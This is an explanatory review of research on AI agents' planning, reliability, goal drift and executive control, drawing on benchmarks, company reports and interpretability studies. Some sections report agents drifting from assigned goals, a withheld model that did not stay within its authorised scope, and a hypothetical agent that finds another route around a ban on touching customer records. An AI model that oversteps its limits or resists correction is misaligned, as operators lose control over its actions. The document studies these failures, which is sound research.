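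Long tasks become much harder when each error makes further errors more likely. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time. If its reliability falls to 97% per step after the fiftieth step, it completes the task only 13% of the time.

This result need not contradict Hamilton's finding that the risk declines, because the two analyses measure different things. Sinha and colleagues followed a model through identical steps, while Hamilton compared tasks of very different difficulty. In such a mix, the easy tasks can make the overall risk fall even if the agent gets worse during each attempt.

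Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but training them to reason before answering largely did. A reasoning model can work out each step afresh instead of continuing the pattern of its earlier replies. Leading models now reason by default, so this weakness may be mostly gone for simple steps like these. This is one of the clearer cases in which a new kind of training helped where size alone did not, although that training also took compute.

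### Keeping a goal in force

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has speculated that long-term coherence is what separates language models from digital co-workers. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests this coherence by having an agent run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. The agent orders stock, sets prices, collects the takings and pays a small daily fee. These tasks are easy, but a run can last for months of simulated time.

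Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did best, ending with about $2,200 on average, but in its worst run it finished with less than it had started with. Every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught up in an irrelevant problem, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't generally begin when the context window filled up, so lack of space was not the main cause. We can't infer much about current agents from models this old, but the test shows why an average can mislead, since a shop owner who needs the machine to stay in business cares more about the worst run.

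An agent can also remain coherent while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then pressured them to depart from it. In the harder version, the agent first worked toward an instrumental goal, one that was only a means to something else. The researchers then measured how far it strayed from its assigned goal. A strongly worded goal nearly eliminated drift in one of the other settings but was not enough in this one.

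The agents seem to have drifted because they were continuing an established pattern of behaviour, much as Sinha's models continued a pattern of errors, and not just because the original instruction was by then a long way back in the text. Arike and colleagues tested the effect of distance by replacing the first phase with a single message that repeated one token. The instruction was still far back, but the agents drifted less. Another version kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. Drift was higher, and it was highest in the agents that had drifted most in the original experiment.

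Newer agents are much better at resisting direct pressure to change goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and recent models mostly kept to this goal when the simulation pushed them toward another. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often kept pursuing the wrong goal. This could easily happen in a company that switches to a better model halfway through a project, or has a cheap agent start jobs that an expensive one finishes.

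Stronger goal-keeping isn't always an improvement. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction by the people in charge of it. An agent also needs to recognise which new instructions have the authority to change its goal.

### Reliability and accuracy

An average success rate leaves out whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a measure of this, called outcome consistency. If an agent completes task $t$ in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its attempts, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

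$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their attempts. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task, so its consistency is 0.04. A manager could give the first agent just the six tasks it can do, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work. GPT-5 had the same result every time on two-thirds of METR's tasks of around two hours, which implies a consistency of at least 0.67.

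An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency, so consistency should be read alongside accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore also measures robustness and predictability. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy when faults occur with its accuracy under normal conditions. Predictability includes how often an agent is more confident about a task it completes than about one it fails. If an agent's confidence is lower on tasks it is likely to fail, it can ask for help with them, which makes a moderate success rate much more acceptable.

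On two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. An agent can evidently learn to do more tasks without becoming much more reliable at tasks it already completed some of the time.

### What companies report about their own agents

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under the direction of people, who still set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By the standard that a system must control its own work, many of these successes should be credited partly to the researchers who stepped in.

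OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures provide another test of whether the failure rate is constant. If it were, a task twice as long would be like two tasks in a row, so the success rate would be squared. October's 46% would fall to 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. As in METR's data, success falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate predicts.

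Agents' success seems to depend more on the kind of work than on its length. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Length may explain some of this difference if monitoring tasks tend to be short. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

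#### Sixteen minutes or four hours

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used the November figures to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for agents inside OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google was about nine minutes. METR's chart gives four hours for Mythos Preview, and extrapolations for newer models go much higher. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

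His estimate of 16 minutes is plausible given OpenAI's data. Hamilton's formula, fitted to the two October success rates, gives an 80% horizon of roughly ten minutes before any such allowance. But two data points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% horizon is well outside the range of task lengths they cover.

The comparison with METR is less secure, because METR times people who are new to the task, whereas OpenAI estimates the time for its own kind of work. Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Four hours is fifteen times as long as 16 minutes, so a tenfold difference in speed could alone account for most of the gap with Mythos Preview, but not for all of the 33-fold gap that Naam finds when he extrapolates to newer models. The messiness of real work probably explains some of the remainder, which fits METR's finding that agents do worse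 on messy tasks.

#### How far to trust the figures

The companies' figures cover real work, which no benchmark does, and far more of it than an outside researcher could observe. But researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents always complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, even though the agents have not improved. The figures could also understate progress if researchers who have come to trust their agents give them harder work.

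In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and "leading" work is harder to define than finishing it. Such a large increase under the same rating method is some evidence of a real shift, but the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates.

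METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of this to AI, though mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

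Self-reported figures can show that agents are doing more of a company's work and where they still need help, but not why the agents improved, because the models, harnesses, tasks and researchers' habits all changed together.

### Research without a set answer

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work where much of the job is deciding what to do. They gave agents the central questions of two good papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

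The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. The agents could plan and persist well enough to write code and run experiments for six days, but they lacked the judgement to choose experiments that would answer the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers may have been biased toward their own approach. A capable researcher might also make little progress on an unfamiliar question in six days. But METR's newest tests suggest a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to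 grow exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training may be part of the reason, because open-ended research is hard to score for reinforcement learning. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and experts may still disagree.

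The gap may be narrowing. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections of a few employees, but they concern the ability that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

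### Staying within the task

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This could be a failure of inhibitory control, in which the agent accepts a limit but fails to follow it when an obvious next action would cross it. The agent may instead be disposed to give more weight to finishing the task than to respecting the limit.

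An agent that breaks rules because of weak inhibition should slip briefly, and more often in long or complicated jobs. Told not to touch customer records, it might open one because that file comes next in its list. Repeating the limit just before that action should help, much as a short instruction made GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek abandon failing tools in Ye's experiment. An agent with the wrong disposition might instead state the rule correctly and then spend twenty steps finding another route to the records, which takes planning, persistence and a good memory of what it has tried.

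Better executive function should reduce slips, but it would make an agent with the wrong disposition more effective at getting around its limits. Reinforcement learning could encourage both faults if it rewards an agent for finishing tasks and doesn't score how it finished them. An agent may also overstep because its instructions never made the limit clear. Counting violations can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to examine the steps that led to each violation and repeat the same job with the limit stated at different points.

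## Experiments that add, remove or trace the parts of a planner

Scores and company figures show what a system achieved, but not which part of it did the planning. To find that out, researchers have to add a part, remove one, or alter a state inside a neural network, and then see whether the system's behaviour changes. Many of these experiments used small or old models, so they are better evidence about mechanisms than about current performance.

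### A planner made of six modules

The Modular Agentic Planner divides planning among six copies of a language model, each with its own instructions. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built it from GPT-4 because of a failure Momennejad had found earlier. Language models asked to find a route through a set of rooms often went through doors that didn't exist, but correctly called those same steps impossible when asked about them separately. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, a later version in Nature Communications, concludes more generally that models can often perform each planning function on its own but struggle to coordinate them.

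The modules do the following jobs:

- The Task Decomposer sets an intermediate goal.
- The Actor proposes moves.
- The Monitor rejects moves that break the rules and explains why.
- The Predictor works out the state that a move would lead to.
- The Evaluator estimates how many moves then remain.
- The Orchestrator decides when the system has reached a goal.

Mondal and colleagues compare the modules with regions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The Monitor, for example, corresponds to a region that detects conflict. The modules resemble these regions only in function, because all six are the same model with different prompts.

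One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, with numbers in place of disks and lists in place of pegs, so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on descriptions of the puzzle. Only the last number in a list can move, and it must be larger than every number in the list it joins. Suppose list A contains 0, 1 and 2, and all three have to end up in list C. The planner might proceed like this:

1. The Task Decomposer sets the goal of getting 1 and 2 into list B, which would leave 0 free to move to C.
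2. The Actor proposes moving 2 to B or to C. Both moves are legal, so the Monitor accepts them.
3. The Predictor and the Evaluator look one move further. If 2 goes to C and 1 to B, one move remains. If 2 goes to B and 1 to C, three remain. The planner therefore moves 2 to C.
4. If the Actor now proposes moving 1 to C as well, the Monitor rejects this because 1 is smaller than 2.
5. Once 1 and 2 are in B, the Orchestrator declares the intermediate goal reached, and the search starts again with the final goal.

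The table compares the planner with GPT-4 under other methods, and with versions of itself that lack one part.

| Method | Solved, three disks | Solved, four disks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-4 with two solved examples | 46% | 1% |
| GPT-4 with examples of step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 5% |
| Several copies of GPT-4 that debate | 25% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method | 6% | 0% |
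| Modular Agentic Planner | 74% | 24% |
| Planner without Task Decomposer | 50% | not tested |
| Planner without tree search | 32% | not tested |
| Planner without Monitor | 27% | not tested |

The debating copies all had the same role and did worse than a single copy with two examples, so adding copies of the model doesn't explain the planner's success. Each removal also lowered the score considerably. Without the Monitor, 31% of the moves were illegal, and a problem counted as solved only if every move was legal. At that rate, a four-move plan would be entirely legal 23% of the time, so illegal moves alone can explain nearly all of the drop to 27%.

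The effect of removing the tree search is harder to interpret because this also removes many calls to the model. The experiment didn't hold compute equal, so the drop from 74% to 32% could come from the loss of foresight or compute.

The evidence for transfer is positive but weak. Given examples only from the Tower of Hanoi, the planner solved 6.6% of block puzzles with scrambled names, while GPT-4 with the same examples solved none. With examples from the scrambled puzzles themselves, the planner solved 27.4%, compared with 10.6% for the best alternative. In the room task, it solved 85% of the problems with a locked door. When the rewards in two rooms changed, it solved 48% and GPT-4 with examples solved 54%, but there were only 13 problems, so the difference is less than one problem.

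The design does poorly on the test of whether a system supplies its own control, because people chose the modules, wrote separate instructions for each task and switched modules off where they were too expensive or unnecessary. They also told the Task Decomposer how to divide the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4 without modules improved when it received the same advice, but it still did worse than the modular design.

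#### Letting a model choose the modules

Hao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning*, left more of the design to the model. In their system, BIGMAS, a language model designs a team of up to ten agents for each problem, with roles such as proposing moves or checking them. The agents communicate only through a shared record. An orchestrator reads the whole record and chooses which agent acts next when more than one could.

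BIGMAS raised the score of Claude 4.5 with extended reasoning from 57% to 93% on 100 problems from the Tower of London, Shallice's bead puzzle. GPT-5 rose from 91% to 98% and DeepSeek-V3.2, without extended reasoning, from 6% to 20%. Hao, Dai and colleagues attribute such gains to the custom teams and the shared record, not just to more extensive search, but the results don't establish this. Tree of Thoughts, which has neither feature, solved 18% with DeepSeek-V3.2, two problems fewer than BIGMAS. BIGMAS also used more tokens than a single model, and the experiments didn't remove the shared record or replace the custom teams with a standard one.

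The orchestrator had trouble recognising failure. It averaged 9.4 decisions on Tower of London problems that the system got wrong and 7.3 on those it got right, because it kept passing the work around until it ran out of steps. Access to everything in the shared record evidently wasn't enough for it to detect that the team was making no progress.

### Checkers outside the model

A Monitor that is a language model can approve an illegal move. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, avoid this by leaving the decision to outside checkers, which they call critics. The model proposes a plan, the critics test it, and any errors they find go back to the model for another attempt. The model can also help people specify a vague problem more fully or translate a plan into a form the critics can read. Kambhampati assumes in this design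 that the model can't plan or verify plans.

In the travel-planning version in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), the loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or after ten rounds. If the critics are sound, meaning that they never pass a plan that breaks a rule they check, the system never returns such a plan as finished. But the critics can't make the model find a good plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that this depends on whether the model can generate all the plans that might be needed.

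Suppose each attempt has an independent chance $q$ of being correct. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^{10}$$

A model that is right 10% of the time would succeed on 65% of problems, and one that is right 1% of the time would succeed on fewer than 10%. A model that never produces the right plan will fail however often the critics reject its attempts. Useful feedback should raise these success rates, while repeating the same mistake will lower them.

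The guarantee also covers only what the critics check. In the billing department, a critic could confirm that every corrected invoice adds up. It would still accept a plan to refund a customer twice unless someone had written a rule against it. LLM-Modulo is therefore a sound design for jobs whose rules people can state, but those people still provide much of the executive control.

### Architectures that would control themselves

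Yann LeCun proposed a more ambitious architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the present state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of possible actions. A cost module rates the predicted states, and an actor searches for actions with a low total cost. At a higher level, another world model makes rougher predictions over longer periods, and plans made with it supply subgoals for the level below. A configurator above all these modules adjusts them for the task and sets subgoals. Breaking a task into subgoals is a large part of executive function, and LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to do it.

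Researchers have built some of the rest. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned to predict events from more than a million hours of video, and then learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. It doesn't predict every pixel of the next image. It predicts an internal summary of the scene, and it plans by comparing the predicted summary with the summary of a picture of the goal:

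$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \lVert \hat{z}_n - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{z}_n$ is the summary that the world model predicts after actions $a_1$ to $a_n$. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan, which would let it notice that a block had slipped.

V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, with success rates of 65–80%, but people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one. The system therefore includes perception, a world model and short-range planning, while people did the configurator's work by setting the intermediate goals. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to continue developing world models.

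Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, also want a world model and a configurator, along with goals and an identity that develop inside the system. They call a system "agentic" if its competence lies in workflows that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if that competence arises within the system. Presenting the paper on Hugging Face, Deng wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves". In the paper's proposed architecture, the agent breaks down its own goals, simulates possible actions in its world model and learns when to deliberate and how to regulate itself. It keeps learning during use, both from what happens and from what the paper, as quoted by Downes (2026), calls "hypothetical trajectories" generated by its world model.

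This fits the test of own control well, but a part's location doesn't determine how general it is. A chess program contains all of its control but can only play chess, while a simple notes file outside a model can help with almost any job. It also matters which goals arise inside the system. An agent that repairs billing software needs to set its own subgoals, but the company should still decide whether it repairs the software at all. Xing and colleagues intend their agents to remain under human oversight, which would be harder to maintain if the agents' final goals could change too.

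### What remains when MuZero stops searching

A more direct way to find out what a part contributes is to remove it from a working system. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, suits this because it has a distinct search procedure. Unlike AlphaZero, which searches using the rules it is given, MuZero has to learn a model that predicts the features of the future that matter for choosing a move.

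In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated three uses of search in MuZero. MuZero searches to choose moves during training, which determines the experience it learns from. It also trains its policy to imitate the results of the search, and it can search when it plays after training. The researchers turned these uses on and off in eight environments, including Atari games, simulated bodies that learn to move, Sokoban and Go on a small board.

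Search helped most during training, when it produced better experience and provided targets for the policy. After training, the policy could often choose good moves with little or no search. Shallow search did as well as more complex methods except on the hardest reasoning tasks.

So removing a part can give different results depending on when researchers do it. Someone who switched off search only after training might conclude that it hardly mattered, although the policy would have been worse if trained without it. Similarly, a cook who once had to plan the order of four dishes may later do it from habit, but the planning was necessary to form the habit.

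Hamrick and colleagues found that planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation to unfamiliar situations. If the learned model makes wrong predictions in a new maze, searching further can produce a longer plan based on the same errors. This limit applies to one system with a learned model, and search could help more with a more accurate model.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, results from a small neural network appeared to show that a brain-like hierarchy could replace a great deal of compute. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, by Wang, Li and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, described a network with a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. The fast module took several steps for each step of the slow one.

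The network had 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples per task, without first learning from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on the original ARC puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. If the two-level organisation had caused the high score, it would have been a good candidate for a conceptual advance.

#### ARC Prize's removal experiments

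ARC Prize tested the network on its semi-private puzzles and confirmed a score of 32%, which is impressive for such a small system. To find the cause, its researchers replaced the two modules with a transformer of similar size, the standard design for language models. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original, although they had not tuned it.

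The outer loop mattered much more than the hierarchy. It feeds the network's result back in so that the network can refine its answer several times. In a Sudoku, for example, a first pass might put two sevens in one row, and a later pass could correct the mistake. According to a later summary by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, repeated refinement raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the hierarchy raised it only from about 36% to 39%. Refinement helped especially during training, when the network learned to improve imperfect answers.

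ARC Prize also found that the network transferred little of what it learned from one puzzle to another. Each ARC puzzle includes a few solved examples, and the training data included those from the test puzzles, though not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained the network on those examples alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when the training data also included other puzzles. The network also needed a label for each puzzle, and it had to have seen that label in training, so it couldn't attempt a new puzzle without training on it first. By Chollet's standard, this is a strong reason not to treat the score as evidence of general ability.

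#### A smaller network without the hierarchy

Jolicoeur-Martineau then built the Tiny Recursive Model, which she described in *Less is More* (2025). It replaces the two modules with a single network $f$ of only two layers. The network keeps a current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$, both in the form of numbers. For a question $x$, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

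$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

It repeats this cycle three times in each round of refinement and can go through as many as 16 rounds.

| Test | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 5–7 million |
| Difficult Sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Shortest routes through large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
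| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

On the Sudokus, using separate networks for the notes and the answer lowered the score from 87.4% to 82.4%. Separating the planner from the executor therefore slightly hurt performance on these puzzles.

Repeated refinement is still an idea about how to organise a system, so the result can't be credited to compute alone. But it does use a lot of compute for the size of the network, which the parameter count doesn't show. Each round has three cycles of seven updates, and each update passes through two layers, so one round takes 42 layers of calculation and 16 rounds take 672.

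Most of the performance was real, but the original explanation for it was wrong. Without the removal experiments, other researchers might have spent years developing the hierarchy and neglected the loop that produced most of the performance.

### A separation of control and habit that arose in training

In a different experiment, two levels of control did turn out to have distinct functions, though nobody assigned them. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained two neural networks of the same size on the same information. One proposes an action and the other can override it. Training rewards good actions but penalises complexity:

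$$E_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)]$$

$E_{\pi}[R]$ is the expected reward. $L(\pi_0)$ measures the complexity of the first network's policy, and $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the second network departs from it. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalties. Because the first network has to stay simple, the objective favors using it for whatever comes up often and the second for exceptions.

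In the Stroop task, for example, suppose the first network responds "red" to the word RED 90% of the time. If the ink is also red, the second network needs only 0.15 bits to make the answer certain. If the ink is blue and the task is to name its colour, the second network needs 3.3 bits to override the habit. In the experiment, the second network used the most bits on these conflicting items, and the system also responded to them most slowly, as people do.

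Moskovitz and colleagues also trained the system to navigate to either of two goals, one of which came up more often. When they removed the second network, the system always went to the more frequent goal, regardless of its instructions. This resembles the behaviour of some people with frontal damage and the slip in William James's bedroom story.

The removal shows that only the second network had been maintaining the current goal. Training produced this division of labour, but people created the conditions for it by providing two networks and penalising complexity in one. The system also learned to reach new goals faster than one without the penalty, though only within the same kind of task, such as finding new locations in the same grid.

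### Plans inside trained networks

A network may plan without having a separate planning module that researchers could remove. To test for this, they have to find a supposed plan among the network's internal numbers and then change it. A network may contain information about the future that it never uses, so finding such information doesn't show that it plans. The evidence for planning is much stronger if changing the supposed plan changes the network's behaviour in the corresponding way.

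#### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model the opening line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model's second line ended with "rabbit". A language model produces one word-fragment at a time, so it could in principle have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

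The researchers used a tool that breaks down the model's internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", even though this didn't rhyme.

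These interventions show that the model had chosen a likely ending in advance and that this choice shaped the words leading up to it. This is a small instance of planning backward from a goal. It arose from training on text, without a planning module or an instruction to choose the rhyme first.

However, the plan covers fewer than a dozen words, and its goal comes from a familiar kind of verse. The experiment doesn't show that the model compared several complete lines or could recover if something went wrong. The method also gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

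#### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban requires planning over many more steps. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning alone. The network had no search procedure and no explicit model of the rules, but its recurrent design let it update its internal state several times before each move. It played very well and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was using that time to work something out.

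In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan in a network of this type. They trained probes, simple formulas that read one fact from the network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe read the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another read the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed a map of routes the network had not yet carried out. The map became more accurate as the network updated its state, and the routes seemed to grow both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

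To test whether the network used this map, they altered it. If $h$ is the internal state at a square and $w$ is the pattern that the probe associates with a particular direction, the altered state is

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In one set of levels, the player could take a short route or a long one. The researchers added patterns that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The network usually completed the rest of the new route in its internal map, and the player followed it. This is good evidence that the map was a plan and not just a by-product of the network's decisions.

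*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar network sometimes moved in circles before pushing a box. When the researchers gave it extra time to update its state without moving, many of these circles disappeared. The network had apparently learned to delay an action it couldn't undo while it finished its plan, which looks like a simple form of self-control.

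These networks are far from general control. Each plays a single game with a fixed goal and represents its plan in terms of the squares on that game's board, whereas a task such as repairing billing software has no board. But the networks show that reinforcement learning can produce planning without a built-in search algorithm.

#### A workspace that many processes share

General control would require the same goal to guide many different processes. Global workspace theory is one explanation of how people do this. It holds that specialised processes in the brain work separately until some information enters a central workspace, which makes it available to all of them. BIGMAS, which was inspired by this theory, builds such a workspace outside the models as a shared record. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) investigated whether a language model could have one inside it, made up of verbalizable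 representations, which are internal states that the model can put into words.

Such a workspace would be closer to executive function than a planned rhyme is. If it held the order to leave customer records alone, the order could influence the model's choice of next action, its check on the result and its account of what it was doing. Changing the representation of the order should then change all three. If an intervention changed only the account, it would show that the model could report the order, but it wouldn't show that the order controlled the model's actions.

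A workspace also differs from an executive because it can make both a goal and a tempting alternative available without determining which one guides action. Norman and Shallice's supervisory system favours the actions that serve the goal. BIGMAS had the same problem as a workspace without an executive when its orchestrator received the full record of a failing attempt and continued with it.

### Whether executive control has to be designed

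*Beyond Scaling* (2026) compares today's leading language models to people with frontal lobe damage, who keep their knowledge and language but can't carry out a plan with many steps. It proposes adding an artificial prefrontal cortex, a separate system with its own memory that breaks down goals and chooses tools. The comparison fits some evidence, such as how often OpenAI's researchers had to intervene in longer tasks. But it is only an analogy, and the Sokoban network planned without a separate planning system.

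Park (2026), in *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how human memory works. The hippocampus, a brain structure, helps people remember an event after experiencing it once. People acquire habits through many repetitions and small corrections. Park points out that training a language model resembles habit formation, because it makes many small adjustments across a large network. Park concludes that long-term strategic planning can't arise from this kind of learning alone and that models need an added explicit memory.

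The Sokoban network is evidence against a general version of this claim, since it learned to plan through such small adjustments. It doesn't refute Park's narrower claim about long-term planning, because a game lasts at most a few hundred moves and the whole board stays in view. An agent that has to remember in March what a customer agreed to in January needs a way to store a single event. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories and Astra's improvement when its history was managed better both suggest that this part may be worth designing.

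Other parts that once had to come from outside the model have already become less necessary. The modular planner, running on GPT-4 without its tree search or Task Decomposer, solved 27.4% of PlanBench's small block puzzles with scrambled names. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any modules, solved 31 of 45 problems in Corrêa's harder test. The two tests differ in other ways, but later models clearly brought a much larger gain than the modules did. Training apparently made the models better at checking moves and tracking states, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better method from that of more compute.

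Training can produce planning, at least in a game or a formal puzzle, so planning doesn't have to be a separate, hand-built part of a system. The same may be true of the other executive functions. None of the interventions has shown that training can produce a single form of control that works across unrelated tasks, which is a harder problem. Successful training has also depended on design choices, such as MuZero's search, the outer loop in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the penalty on complexity in Moskovitz's networks.

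Engineers may have reasons to keep some control outside a model even if training could put all of it inside. They can read and quickly change the rule that an outside checker applies. In contrast, researchers had to train probes to read a plan inside the Sokoban network, even though the player in that game can only move in four directions.

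## Studies that separate computing power from better methods

Developers usually add new methods and more compute at the same time. Researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by comparing data on many models and by training small models with old and new methods. They found that some of the most valuable methods help little without a lot of compute, so the two contributions may not be cleanly separable.

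### The argument about scaling

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He argues that researchers tend to assume the amount of compute is fixed, in which case the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about its subject. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, a general method with far more compute overtakes the program that relies on human knowledge. One of his examples is chess, where Deep Blue's massive search dismayed researchers who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Deep Blue also contained a good deal of grandmasters' knowledge, so it is an imperfect example of a general method.

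Sutton wants researchers to stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. Somebody still has to invent those methods, so none of this implies that hardware is enough. People now disagree about whether training on text followed by reinforcement learning is already general enough to reach AGI with more compute.

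In a survey accompanying a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Of the 475 people surveyed, 67% were academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The article also lists weaknesses that the report's 24 experts saw in current systems, including long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for particular events.

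The survey is dated. AAAI published it in March 2025, six months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. If reasoning training was a new idea in 2024, the respondents could be right about scaling even if a model developed from today's reaches AGI.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, also expects that new ideas will be needed. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, followed by another age of research from 2026.

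A week later, his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that an industry now builds practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel (Patel, 2025). If developers were close to a system that learned as people do, he argues, drilling these skills one at a time would soon be pointless. But companies may pay for the drilling because it is profitable now, and practice at thousands of skills might produce a more general learner.

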